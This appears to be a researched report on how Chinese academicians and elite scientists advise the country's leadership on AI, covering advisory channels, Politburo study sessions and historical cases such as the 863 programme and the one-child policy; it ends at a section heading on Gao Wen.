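# Academicians and Elite Scientists as Advisers to China's Leadership on AI

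## Who the academicians are and how their advice reaches China's leaders

China has two national academies for science and technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE). Their members hold the title of academician, the country's highest scientific honour, and have a duty to advise the state. Some of those who work on artificial intelligence (AI) lecture the Politburo (the two dozen or so officials who head the Communist Party), sit on expert committees and help draft national plans. A few scholars without the title do much the same. They may tell the leadership that advanced AI could escape human control, that China must win a technological competition, or both. Outsiders can seldom read the advice, since most of it travels in restricted documents. The public evidence is indirect and consists of official summaries of meetings, published plans,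 speeches, new institutions and the leaders' own words. Judging it requires knowing who the advisers are, how their views reach the leadership and what they risk by being frank.

### The two academies

CAS created its Academic Divisions, the bodies to which its members belong, in 1955. The CAE was founded in 1994 as an institution of the State Council, China's cabinet. After the November 2025 election, CAS had 908 members and a further 173 foreign members, while the CAE had 1,002 and a further 148, according to *Science, engineering academies add members* (Wang, 2025). Few of these members have first-hand knowledge of AI. Of the 73 full members who joined CAS in that election, 11 entered the Division of Information Technical Sciences (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025), which also covers fields other than AI.

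Elections take place every two years, and nobody can apply. In 2014 both academies limited the right to nominate to academicians and learned societies, taking it away from ministries, local governments, research institutes and universities, according to *两院修章程立新规 让院士之“钢”用于创新之“刃”* (Sun, 2014), a news dispatch on the academies' revised charters. *China Announces Qualified Candidate List for 2025 Academician Selection* (2025), from the CAS Academic Divisions (CASAD), gave 639 qualified candidates for CAS and 660 for the CAE. About one in nine was elected. Members are elected for their careers in research or engineering, not for their judgement about policy or about the dangers of a technology that hardly existed when many of them made their names.

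Academicians receive medical care and travel on the same terms as a vice-minister, and local governments add their own subsidies. The title also has commercial value. Sixth Tone's *China's Top Science Body to Experts*, an article on the code of conduct CAS issued in 2023, repeats a Chinese newspaper's account of a specialist in digestive diseases who joined more than 80 "workstations" within six months of entering the CAE. These workstations are advisory posts with companies and local governments.

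Academicians are members for life. At 80 they become "senior" members, who can still attend meetings but can no longer hold academic leadership positions or nominate and elect colleagues (Beijing Review, 2014). The two academies run a joint committee of 26 to 30 people that conveys senior members' suggestions to the state, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. So Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China who was born in 1935, can no longer vote for new academicians but can still send advice through the committee.

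Foreign academicians, who are not Chinese citizens, have a weaker position. *比较视野下的中国科学院外籍院士制度初步研究* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2019) compares foreign membership in CAS and in academies abroad; three of the four people who wrote it work in the CAS bureau that looks after academicians. It reports that foreign academicians may make recommendations on Chinese science and that CAS holds a symposium for them at its biennial assembly. At the 2018 symposium, they discussed China's scientific development with leaders of the State Council. But they belong to no division, which Wang and colleagues think makes it hard for them to take a real part in the divisions' work. A foreign academician who takes Chinese citizenship can become a full academician. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, did so in December 2016. An academician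 who takes a foreign nationality automatically gives up the title.

CASAD's description of itself as the state's highest advisory body on science and technology is somewhat overstated. CASAD's *General Assembly*, a page on the members' biennial meeting, lists studying and implementing national strategies and policies as the meeting's first function, which is closer to carrying out decisions than to questioning them. Members also advise part-time, unlike researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, who do such work full-time (China Daily, 2015).

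### The routes that advice takes

The most formal route is the academy study. A ministry can request one, or an academy can start its own; CASAD's *Consultation and Evaluation* lists both kinds. The leadership has recently raised the standing of this work. CAS was designated a "National S&T Think Tank" in 2025 and presented its first major output under that name in July 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Releases Think Tank Outputs in Beijing* (2026). It is unclear how much of this work is public. Lu Yongxiang, president of CAS until 2011, once proposed opening all the academy's consultancy reports that touched no national secrets, according to a report by He for the news service SciDev.Net. His proposal implies that many of them were closed. Even a published study shows what a group could agree on, which may differ from what any single member thinks about AI.

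An academician can also write a proposal alone. CAS lists "Consultation Proposals from CAS Members" among its think tank's products. Because the author chooses the subject, a proposal is better evidence of conviction than a study that a ministry ordered. However, the famous proposals are a biased sample, because most of them are ones that worked.

Scholars of Chinese politics have most closely studied the internal report (*neican*), a short restricted document that carries information or advice to officials. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, which presents work by the political scientist Wang Shaoguang, explains that the report is attractive because it can reach a decision-maker directly, without passing through each level of the bureaucracy. *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao 2022) describes how the system works, based on interviews with six officials,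 nine scholars and three university administrators. A report is normally about 6,000 words long and sets out a problem, a remedy and who should act. The author submits it through a think tank, a university, a local Party office or the news agency Xinhua. The Party's Central General Office receives such material every day, edits it and compiles internal journals for the leaders. A leader who wants something done writes an instruction (*pishi*) on the report, which puts the agencies concerned under pressure to act quickly.

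Very few reports get that far. One official told Zhao that the General Office receives tens of thousands a year and that the "core leader", Xi Jinping, writes on a few hundred. The wording of the instruction also matters. One scholar Zhao interviewed had received two instructions. The first asked a named official to have a particular department deal with the matter, and ministries soon began an investigation. The second asked only that "the relevant departments" study the report, and it had little effect.

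Taotao Zhao and Ke Xiao's *Does academic opinion matter*, in Melbourne Asia Review, counted 8,878 reports from universities in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021. Agencies accepted a little under half of them on average. Acceptance does not necessarily mean influence over China's leaders, since a city office can accept a report that nobody in Beijing reads. One interviewee also described leaders as increasingly cautious about writing instructions at all.

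These statistics cover the humanities and social sciences, so they describe policy scholars better than computer scientists. Natural scientists appear to use the channel too. An official in a municipal agency told Zhao about long-running arrangements with researchers in chemistry and biology, and Zhao thinks changes to academic evaluation in 2020 were meant to attract more natural scientists. The number of reports about AI submitted this way is unknown.

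Because internal reports are secret, the Party expects franker discussion in them than in public and tolerates more criticism. According to Zhao, an author whose report displeases a leader faces little political risk beyond never getting an instruction from that leader, although local officials resent it when scholars report their failings to Beijing. An AI scientist could therefore be blunter in an internal report than at a conference about the dangers of the technology or the weaknesses of Chinese laboratories. But the leader's reply is also classified, and Zhao concludes that the reports' influence on policy is hard to trace.

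Counsellors of the State Council are a much smaller group. The premier appoints them to investigate questions and put proposals to the government. Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua, is one of them, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Lan Xue*. His appointment shows that he has access, but not what he has used it for.

Seats in the legislature, the National People's Congress, and in its advisory counterpart, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, offer a more public platform. Members submit motions and proposals at the annual sessions each spring, and the Chinese press covers many of them. Academicians have held senior positions in the advisory body. According to a biography from Northwest A&F University, Xu Guanhua, a remote-sensing specialist and CAS academician, chaired its committee for education, science, culture, health and sport and also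 served as minister of science and technology. Careers like his make it hard to separate advisers from officials. Because members know the press may report their proposals, these are a better guide to what an academician can safely say than to what the same person would write in an internal report.

The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023, stands above all these routes. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the commission power to deliberate on national strategy for science and technology, determine strategic tasks and major research projects, and coordinate the layout of national laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology provides its executive arm. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* places the commission at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the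 innermost group of leaders.

The commission has more authority than the several "leading small groups" it replaced, according to Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*. Those groups, most of them under the State Council, mainly coordinated ministries, whereas the commission makes policy and can issue authoritative documents in its own name. Its creation also moved the lead in science policy from the government to the Party. Naughton and colleagues count it as the fourth top-level body of this kind since the early 1960s, each created in response to a foreign threat, in this case American sanctions. Scientists who advise the commission are advising people who already see technology as a matter of national security.

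The 2023 plan keeps an existing National Science and Technology Advisory Commission and makes it report to the new commission. It also puts a national commission on the ethics of science and technology under the new commission's leadership. The plan does not specify who sits on the advisory commission. Naughton and colleagues forecast that both academies would have seats on the new commission, beside the economic ministries and the military. The new commission has the most power over Chinese science, but it is among the least transparent bodies. Beijing had announced no members by mid-June 2023, and state media reported a first meeting only on 21 August, according to The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023).

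Some contacts more specific to AI take place through Politburo study sessions, where an outside expert usually lectures the leaders, and through the science ministry's AI expert committees. Another channel is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was set up in February 2025 and serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

### The people who recur

A small number of names turn up in almost every discussion of scientific advice on AI in China.

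| Person | Main post | Academy title |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) | Professor and founding dean, Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua University | Academician, CAS |
| Gao Wen | Founding director, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Academician, CAE |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | Foreign academician, CAE |
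| Zheng Nanning | Professor and former president, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Academician, CAE |
| Tan Tieniu | Party secretary, Nanjing University (appointed 2022) | Academician, CAS |
| Pan Yunhe | Professor and former president, Zhejiang University | Academician, CAE |
| Zhang Bo | Professor, Tsinghua University | Academician, CAS |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, CAS | None |
| Xue Lan | Dean, Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University | None |

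Biographies and news reports often call Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, an academician or a member of the CAE. More precisely, he is a foreign academician, which matters when counting how many full academicians have taken a position on AI.

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan owe their influence to posts on advisory bodies rather than to academy titles. Zeng is employed by a CAS institute, which is easy to confuse with being a member of the academy. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, from Zeng's own research site, lists seats on the United Nations advisory body on AI and, since 2019, on a committee for AI governance under China's science ministry. Xue directs the national expert committee on AI governance, according to Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026). The Blavatnik School of Government's *Xue Lan* also lists a national committee for strategic consultation and review.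 Xue probably deals with the government on AI policy more regularly than most of the 1,910 full academicians do.

### Danger and competition

These advisers talk about AI in two ways. The first concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the very large harm they could cause. The two main frontier risks are that people misuse a model, for instance to design a weapon, and that they lose control of it, so that nobody can correct, restrain or shut it down.

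The competitiveness framing presents AI chiefly as a contest between nations, which China should meet with investment, self-reliance and rapid adoption. China's leaders usually use this framing when they address scientists. On 9 July 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the assembled members of both academies to work for self-reliance and breakthroughs in core technologies. Xinhua's summary of the speech, *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026), describes AI as a way to speed up research and does not mention its possible dangers.

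An adviser can worry about AI's dangers and also about China falling behind. Both concerns come from the belief that AI will become very powerful, so the advisers don't divide neatly into two camps. Someone who expects, within ten years, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, has more reason than a sceptic to fear it and to want China to have it. The practical requests overlap too. Research on controlling advanced models requires chips, trained people and the models themselves, all of which a national champion also needs. A scientist may also stress danger when talking to foreign colleagues and catching up when talking to a ministry, and mean both.

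The two concerns lead to different advice on a narrower set of decisions, such as whether a laboratory should delay a model it cannot yet control if an American rival will not wait, whether China should accept limits on training that it cannot verify abroad, and whether it should share safety findings with a competitor. An adviser who recommends a step that would slow development shows which concern they put first. Calls for "safe and controllable" AI, a stock phrase of Chinese policy, and general wishes for China to lead reveal much less, because they commit nobody to giving anything up.

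### What advisers stand to gain and lose

Chinese AI scientists in public universities and laboratories depend on the state for funding, and the leading ones depend on it for whole institutions. The commission that sets national research tasks also coordinates the layout of the national laboratories. So when the head of a large laboratory tells officials that China is short of computing power, the statement is both expert advice and a budget request. It may well be true, but it deserves less weight because the laboratory head would have a reason to make it either way. The same applies when a scientist who runs a safety institute warns that safety needs more funding.

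Full academicians of CAS also have a written obligation to work on national technology goals. China Daily reported that the 2023 code of conduct requires them to take the initiative in "key core technologies and industrial development". The press accounts of the code mention no comparable duty on frontier risk.

Academics have financial and career incentives to write internal reports. Zhao found institutions that paid up to 100,000 yuan for a report on which a member of the Politburo Standing Committee had written an instruction, when an academic earned 90,000 to 120,000 yuan a year. Some universities treat such an instruction as roughly equal to an article in a leading international journal when deciding promotions. The General Office accepts only reports on topics that the leaders favour and consider urgent, and Zhao concludes that academics have adjusted their interests to fit. This makes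 it harder to tell whether scientists persuaded the leadership to care about AI risk. If reports on the subject multiplied after Xi first mentioned it, the scholars may have been following him.

Many senior scientists are also members of the Communist Party, and some hold office in it. Tan Tieniu, for example, is listed in the table as a Party secretary, the top political officer of a Chinese university. Party discipline forbids members to attack central policy in public, even if they argue against it internally. CAS sees some danger in mixing the roles. Its rules, as described by Sixth Tone, bar academicians in leading Party or government posts from nominating or electing others while in office.

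Academicians risk penalties for open dissent even if they are outside the Party. The 2023 code requires their public statements to agree with the general policy of the Party's Central Committee. The academies' charters provide for revoking the title of members who harm the national interest and break the law, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Urges Academicians to Observe Laws, Ethics* (2016) restated this provision. These rules don't ban discussion of dangerous AI, but they mean that an academician who publicly warns of loss of control has probably judged the subject permissible, and that a colleague's silence is weak evidence of indifference.

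The code also bars academicians from commenting outside their own field. The Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Party committee, defended this rule as protecting scientists whose stray remarks had caused public controversy. In the AI debate, Andrew Yao can discuss the control of advanced AI as a computer scientist, while a CAS physicist or biologist with the same worry has to find a professional reason to raise it.

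## Earlier cases in which scientists changed policy at the top

Historians know far more about older scientific advice than about academicians' advice to the leadership on AI, because participants have since spoken about it and some of the papers have been released. In 1986 four scientists persuaded Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, to start a national technology programme with one letter. Around 1980 a missile engineer's population projections helped to justify the one-child policy. In 2018 a biologist announced the birth of gene-edited twins, his colleagues protested, and the state rewrote its laws. In all these cases the scientists probably had less influence on policy than most accounts suggest.

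### The letter of March 1986 and the 863 Programme

In March 1983 US President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield nicknamed "Star Wars". According to *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), a history of China's space programme, the speech started almost three years of argument among experts in the upper levels of the Chinese bureaucracy. One camp wanted China to respond with its own high-technology drive, while the other preferred modest projects with quick returns until the economy was stronger. Neither side won, so the existing policy of modest projects continued.

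On 3 March 1986 four veterans of the nuclear weapons programme bypassed the bureaucracy with a proposal for developing high technology. Wang Daheng, a specialist in optics, drafted it, and three others signed it with him: the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun and Yang Jiachi, who worked on spacecraft and automatic control. They had spent more than a month revising it, according to *863计划* (Liu, 2019), an article on the history of the 863 programme. They argued that China could not buy real high technology from abroad, that it should use the experts it already had to train the next generation, and that a late start might be impossible to make up. Yin Chuanhong's profile of Wang Daheng quotes their warning that a country which slackened even slightly would never recover. According to *The Futurists of Beijing* (Gewirtz, 2019), they named seven fields for investment,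 including information technology, and wanted civilian uses to come before military ones.

The four bypassed their institutions. Wang Daheng gave the proposal to Zhang Hong, who had once shared an office with him and later married Deng's daughter. In an admiring profile, Yin openly calls this going through the "back door". Deng replied on 5 March, two days after the date on the letter. He called the proposal very important, told Premier Zhao Ziyang to discuss it with experts and the responsible officials, and said the decision must not wait.

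Three days later Zhao asked Song Jian, the head of the State Science and Technology Commission, to organise a team. About 200 experts began working on a plan in April. When they disagreed over whether the plan should serve the military or the economy, Deng chose technology that could serve both, with priority for civilian uses. The leadership approved the plan in October and issued it on 18 November. The name "863" stands for the year and month of the letter.

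While the experts were still debating, officials asked Wang Ganchang what the programme would cost. He suggested 200 million yuan a year according to Xinmin Weekly (2019), but only 10 million according to Kulacki and Lewis. Both report that the leadership granted 10 billion, which astonished the four. Kulacki and Lewis put this at about half the annual defence budget, and Xinmin Weekly compares it with total state spending of about 200 billion yuan that year. Both comparisons use a single year's spending, but the planners expected the work to take about 15 years. If the 10 billion covered the whole period, it came to roughly 670 million a year, a little over three times the figure Xinmin Weekly gives for Wang's suggestion.

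Official histories, including the page on the programme by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credit the four scientists and Deng's "strategic vision". Gewirtz, who used nearly 500 leaked documents about Zhao, gives the premier a much larger role. Zhao had read the American futurist Alvin Toffler, and in October 1983 he told officials that a "New Technological Revolution" might let China skip some stages of industrial development. He set up research groups to plan a response, and a year later the Party adopted the idea in its main decision on economic reform. The four scientists opened their proposal with Zhao's phrase. Deng's note assigned the work to Zhao by name, but many later accounts quote a version that omits his name. Zhao fell from power in 1989, and the Party has largely removed him from its histories.

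If Gewirtz is right, the government had already been preparing such a policy for more than two years when the letter arrived. The letter still mattered because Deng himself supported the cautious development plans that the four wanted to change, and his order ended a deadlock that Zhao had failed to break as premier.

The space part of the programme went much less smoothly. Its experts wanted a space station and human spaceflight, while opponents inside and outside the industry thought a poor country should spend the money elsewhere. The experts also could not agree on a vehicle, and at a meeting in 1988 the space shuttle beat the capsule by 84 points to 83.69. In January 1991 a deputy minister had Zhang Hong secretly pass a new proposal to Deng's brother-in-law at a meeting, using the same messenger and family connection as in 1986. Approval still took until September 1992, after an admiral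 had also written to the top leaders. The private route could not make up for Deng's retirement, the weak economy and the disagreement among the experts.

Scientists had already won money from the leadership with a letter. In 1981, 89 members of CAS asked it to create a fund for basic research, according to Zhang Cunhao's note to readers of the science funding journal *中国科学基金*. The academy got its fund in 1982, and the State Council set up a national science foundation in 1986. Like the four in 1986, these scientists were asking the leadership to fund work that they or their peers would do.

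### Song Jian and the one-child policy

Song Jian, whom Zhao chose to organise the 863 plan, had already been involved in a far more consequential decision about population. He had studied cybernetics, the science of controlling machines and other systems, in the Soviet Union, and had designed missiles. In the late 1970s he began working on population. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who studied China's population politics for two decades, told Marketplace (2010) that he kept the formulas from his missile work and changed only the inputs.

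A control engineer describes a missile by its current state, a rule for how that state changes, and a control that someone can adjust. In a population model of this kind, the state is the number of people at each age. Each year some people die, the survivors grow a year older, and women of childbearing age have babies. The control is the fertility rate, the number of children an average woman has in her lifetime. A modeller can project the population a century ahead at different fertility rates, or start from a desired population and work out which rate would produce it.

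The answer depends heavily on the population target. A fertility rate of about 2.1 children per woman keeps a population stable in the long run, while at a rate of 1 each generation is roughly half the size of its parents'. China had nearly a billion people in 1980. Song's ideal was 700 million, according to *One-child policy*, an online essay based on Wikipedia and therefore a weak source for such an important figure. Under such a target, even two children per couple would be too many, because China then had so many young people that births would have exceeded deaths for decades at that rate.

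The model also assumed that the state could set fertility much as an engineer sets a rudder. Greenhalgh argues that Song lacked reliable population data for the model and ignored what the policy would do to people. Many rural families found having only one child unthinkable. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic of the one-child limit, made this point in key meetings but lost the argument.

Song was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist whom Mao had trusted on science, and Qian's backing helped Song into an influential post, according to a review in *Science* reproduced in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). The review also describes the period as one of renewed faith in evidence and openness to the West.

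Greenhalgh thinks the leaders listened mainly because of the standing of defence science. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that defence science's resources and the self-confidence of an elite scientist let Song freely adapt the work of the Club of Rome, a Western group known for computer models of a world running out of resources. He used the result to redefine the population problem and persuaded the leaders that one child for almost every couple was "the only way out". This broke a political deadlock over how strict the policy should be. The publisher's summary of her later book, *Just One Child*, makes the stronger claim that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policymaking.

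Other scholars object that the leaders did not need Song to tell them to restrict births. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, show that coercion began in the early 1970s. The State Council set national targets for population growth in 1971. The campaign that followed allowed urban couples two children and rural couples three, and officials harassed women with unauthorised pregnancies into having abortions. As much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy. Enforcement was also becoming harsher before the policy formally began. Birth-control operations, including sterilisations and abortions, rose from 21.7 million in 1978 to 30.6 million in 1979.

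Wikipedia's *One-child policy* gives the strongest form of the objection to Greenhalgh's account. It reports that central officials decided in 1979 to promote a one-child limit and learned of Song's work only in 1980. It counts Liang among those who reject her account. His view carries some weight because he attended one of the main meetings and lost the argument there, so he could easily have blamed Song for the outcome, but he does not. Whyte, writing for E-International Relations, takes a middle position, arguing that the leaders after Mao were anxious to raise income per person and already wanted stricter limits, perhaps even one child per family, when Song, a well-connected rocket scientist, presented his calculations.

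The dates make it hard to believe that Song gave the leaders the idea. But his projections may have made a nearly universal one-child rule look like the result of a calculation and weakened officials who wanted something milder. If so, they could still have affected millions of families, and the case would show that a scientist can have great influence and be badly wrong. *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016) reports that fertility had fallen well below the replacement level by the turn of the century and that the country now has an estimated 20 to 40 million surplus men.

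### The gene-edited babies

On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, claimed to have altered the genes of two embryos, since born as twin girls, to protect them from HIV. Within about a day 122 scientists had signed a letter condemning the experiment. They wrote that "Pandora's Box has been opened" and called for the findings of an inquiry to be made public, according to the translation in Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment*. The National Health Commission demanded an investigation at almost the same time, according to China Daily's *Scientist under fire following claims of human genetic engineering*. In December Bai Chunli, then president of CAS, co-wrote an editorial in Science with two American academy presidents, titled "Wake-up call from Hong Kong" (Michigan Public,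 2018).

In October 2019 the state set up a national committee on the ethics of science and technology, which the Party later put under its Central Science and Technology Commission. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* explains that the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally because China had no law that directly addressed editing human embryos, only scattered ministry rules. The legislature then filled the gap. In May 2020 it adopted a civil code with an article on research involving human genes and embryos, and an amendment to the criminal law took effect in March 2021, according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*.

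The timing suggests that the 122 signatories did not cause the policy change, since they wrote after the babies had been born and the health commission did not wait for them. Before then, specialists had achieved only guidance. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, in *Gene-edited babies* (2018), cites ethical principles for embryonic stem-cell research that two ministries had issued in 2003. Fifteen years of such documents did not produce a law that fitted He's case. Legal scholars writing since then date the change to the scandal. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* credits the scandal with moving the rules on violations from low-level regulations into laws, and *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* treats it as the start of a new stage in Chinese legislation on embryo research.

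The protests probably helped in a more limited way, by showing the leadership that Chinese biologists would not resist new rules and by letting officials present regulation as something scientists wanted. Experts presumably also shaped the content of the rules, since the justice ministry funded five research projects on genome-editing policy in 2019. But it took international embarrassment to bring about a law, within about two and a half years, after scientists' objections alone had failed to do so.

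### Advice the leaders ignored

Scholars who later sought to end the one-child policy failed for years to change it. In 2001 scholars from China's leading population research institutes formed a team to study its consequences. In April 2004, January 2009 and January 2015, they appealed collectively to policymakers to relax or end it. In November 2013 the government allowed couples to have a second child if one partner was an only child, and it extended this to everyone from January 2016. Wang, Gu and Cai, all critics of the policy, judge that the change came at least a decade late.

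The demographers had access, and their request was moderate. In 2004 Peng Peiyun, a former head of the family-planning commission, submitted a proposal on behalf of official demographers for a gradual move to two children, according to a critical opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026).

Scientists who wanted to relax the one-child policy faced opposition from the family-planning commission, whose existence depended on birth limits. The 2000 census gave a fertility rate of 1.22, and officials revised it upward to 1.8. In 2007 the commission's spokesman said that a rate of 1.2 would make its policies unnecessary. Wang, Gu and Cai also attribute the policy's persistence to leaders who had made population control part of their claim to rule, and to a public that had learned to blame population growth for most of China's problems. The government first relaxed the policy eight months after merging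 the commission into the health ministry.

Events soon supported the demographers. By August 2015, only 1.69 million of the more than 11 million couples eligible under the first relaxation, about 15 per cent, had applied to have a second child. Most couples evidently did not want one. A pilot study in Jiangsu province had already suggested this in 2007–2009, but the demographers' accuracy had not led the leaders to take their advice any sooner.

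### What the cases have in common

| Case | Access to leaders | Fit with what leaders wanted | Proposal | Triggering event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 863 letter, 1986 | Deng's son-in-law | Strong; Zhao had worked on a similar policy since 1983 | State investment in seven fields | Foreign programmes, especially "Star Wars" | Reply in two days, plan in eight months |
| Song Jian, about 1980 | Qian Xuesen's patronage | Strong; birth limits dated from the early 1970s | One child for almost every couple | No single event | One-child policy |
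| Gene editing, 2018 | Mostly public protest | Strong once the scandal broke | An inquiry and tighter control | Birth of the twins | Ethics committee in 11 months, new laws by 2021 |
| Demographers, 2004–2015 | A former minister and collective appeals | Weak | Gradual move to two children | None | Partial change after nine years |

The demographers had access and a concrete proposal, as the successful scientists did, but they lacked a leadership that already wanted to go in their direction. The gene-editing case suggests that a shock can give leaders that motive when advice has not. Song's case shows that a shock is not always necessary, and the foreign programmes of the 1980s took time to have an effect, with three years passing between Reagan's speech and the letter.

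The successful cases cannot prove that any of these conditions causes influence, because, like most famous proposals, they are known for having worked. Measuring how much access helps would require a sample of proposals chosen before anyone knew whether they would succeed, which is impossible because the internal reports are secret. The demographers' case shows that access and a clear proposal are not enough, but it is only one failure, so it doesn't establish that advice against the leaders' wishes always fails.

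The cases also come from periods when the political system worked differently. Deng could start a national programme with a note to the premier, and a scientist could reach him through an old colleague. Xi Jinping's leadership has more formal bodies for scientific advice, and nobody outside knows whether such private routes still exist. Kulacki and Lewis studied three episodes in the space programme and declined to generalise from them, because the more they read, the less the episodes resembled one another.

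Because advice is more likely to succeed when it fits the leaders' existing plans, some successes on AI would be stronger evidence of influence than others. If an academician asks for computing power and the leaders provide it, the leaders may only be doing what they had already planned. Persuading them to hold back an advanced model before any accident would show much more influence. The demographers needed more than a decade to win that kind of concession in full.

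## Direct contact with the top leadership on AI

Scientists have addressed China's top leaders about AI on only a handful of recorded occasions. Two academicians lectured the Politburo, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025, but neither text appears to be public. Two other academicians, Tan Tieniu and Sun Ninghui, lectured the standing committee of the legislature, and the texts of their lectures are public. In June 2024, Xi Jinping answered a letter from Andrew Yao.

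| Date | Scientist or expert | Audience | Subject | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Tan Tieniu, CAS | Legislature's standing committee | AI's development and social impact | Full lecture |
| 31 October 2018 | Gao Wen, CAE | Politburo | State of AI and its trends | Readout |
| 26 April 2024 | Sun Ninghui, CAE | Legislature's standing committee | AI and computing | Full lecture |
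| June 2024 | Andrew Yao, CAS | Xi Jinping, by letter | Yao's work in China | Xi's reply |
| 25 April 2025 | Zheng Nanning, CAE | Politburo | Development and supervision of AI | Readout |
| 30 January 2026 | Yu Xiaohui, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Politburo | Industries of the future | Readout, later Xi's speech |

The standing committee ranks below the Politburo, but its chairman belongs to the innermost group of leaders. The State Council also holds study sessions. At one on AI on 11 February 2026, Premier Li Qiang called for a broad push in innovation, industry and application, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). The session is evidence of the cabinet's interest in AI, but not of any scientist's influence on the cabinet.

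### How a Politburo study session works

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, held the first Politburo collective study session on 26 December 2002, soon after becoming general secretary. Under Xi, the sessions take place about every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

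*The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Yiyi Lu, 2007) describes how the sessions are prepared. The Party's Central Policy Research Office picks the topic and hands it to the ministry in charge of that field. The ministry assembles a research team and proposes a lecturer, whom the Central General Office has to approve. The team usually has three months. Sometimes several teams write competing drafts, and sometimes a colleague writes the lecturer's text. Both Party offices check the final version. Officials from the ministry and the two offices then attend two or three full rehearsals, where they comment even on the speaker's volume and speed.

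A ministry that wants money or powers for a technology helps write the lecture that informs the leaders about it. The lecturer may believe all of it, but the lecture isn't a private opinion, whereas an internal report can be.

Politburo members can propose study session topics from their areas of responsibility, and Party offices and policy institutions can suggest others. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, presumes that the general secretary makes the final choice. The standard session lasts two hours, with 80 minutes of lecturing, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary's closing remarks. Hu usually had two lecturers share the 80 minutes. Xi gradually reduced the number to one and speaks for longer himself. Gore estimates from the published text of Xi's speech at a 2015 session that it took him nearly half an hour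 to read.

Xi also changed who speaks. All 88 lecturers in Hu's first term were scholars, though Lu's figures show that more than half worked for government research institutes. In his first term, Xi invited 35 non-scholars, many of them officials describing their own departments' work, and some sessions had no lecturer. Gore concludes that the sessions have become more a way to signal policy, or even a "political charade", than a way to learn.

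Technology is a partial exception to this trend. Gore's list of sessions between 2017 and 2020 includes four on new technologies (big data, AI, blockchain and quantum technology), and an academician gave the lecture at each. Technology sessions have also become more common, making up about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions by early 2026, compared with around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026).

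Afterwards, Xinhua publishes a readout that gives the topic, summarizes what the general secretary said, and usually names the lecturer. It leaves out the discussion and reduces the lecture to a sentence. The full text of Xi's remarks occasionally appears later. His 2015 speech on Marxist economics came out nearly five years after he gave it.

The readout of the January 2026 session contained only a general call to guard against "related risks". About four months later, the Party journal Qiushi printed Xi's speech, in which he listed technology running out of control among the new kinds of risk to prepare for. Xi and the lecturer may therefore have discussed dangers that a readout does not mention.

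### What else the sessions are for

Lu argues that informing the leaders is a secondary purpose of a session. Staff of the Central General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions did far more to get policies carried out than to improve decisions. A session shows lower officials what the central leadership now cares about, and it brings a new programme a day of press coverage. It also helps the leaders agree among themselves and look modern and studious. Some sessions merely mark anniversaries. Leaders who only want advice can invite an expert to a private talk at any time.

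Two of the uses Lu describes could matter to a scientist worried about AI. First, leaders can use the sessions to assess possible recruits. Wan Gang, then president of Tongji University in Shanghai, lectured on science and technology strategy in December 2004 and was minister of science and technology by 2007, although Lu doubts that one lecture decided such appointments. Second, people outside the leadership can quote a session to support their own cause, as campaigners for the rule of law did after several sessions on legal subjects. A safety researcher applying for funds can likewise quote any sentence about risk in the readout of a session on AI.

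Some lecturers from Hu's time remember real discussion. One, named Liu, told China Daily (2007) that the leaders sometimes disagreed and the debates could be "quite vigorous". Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations, recalled that Hu asked the first question after his 2004 lecture and later discussed it further with him alone. Zhang Li, who ran an education ministry research centre, believed his August 2006 lecture had affected policy, because the government later raised subsidies for poor rural students. These men had an interest in remembering the sessions as important, and Zhang could not know whether the increase was already planned. They all spoke before Xi took over.

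### Gao Wen in 2018

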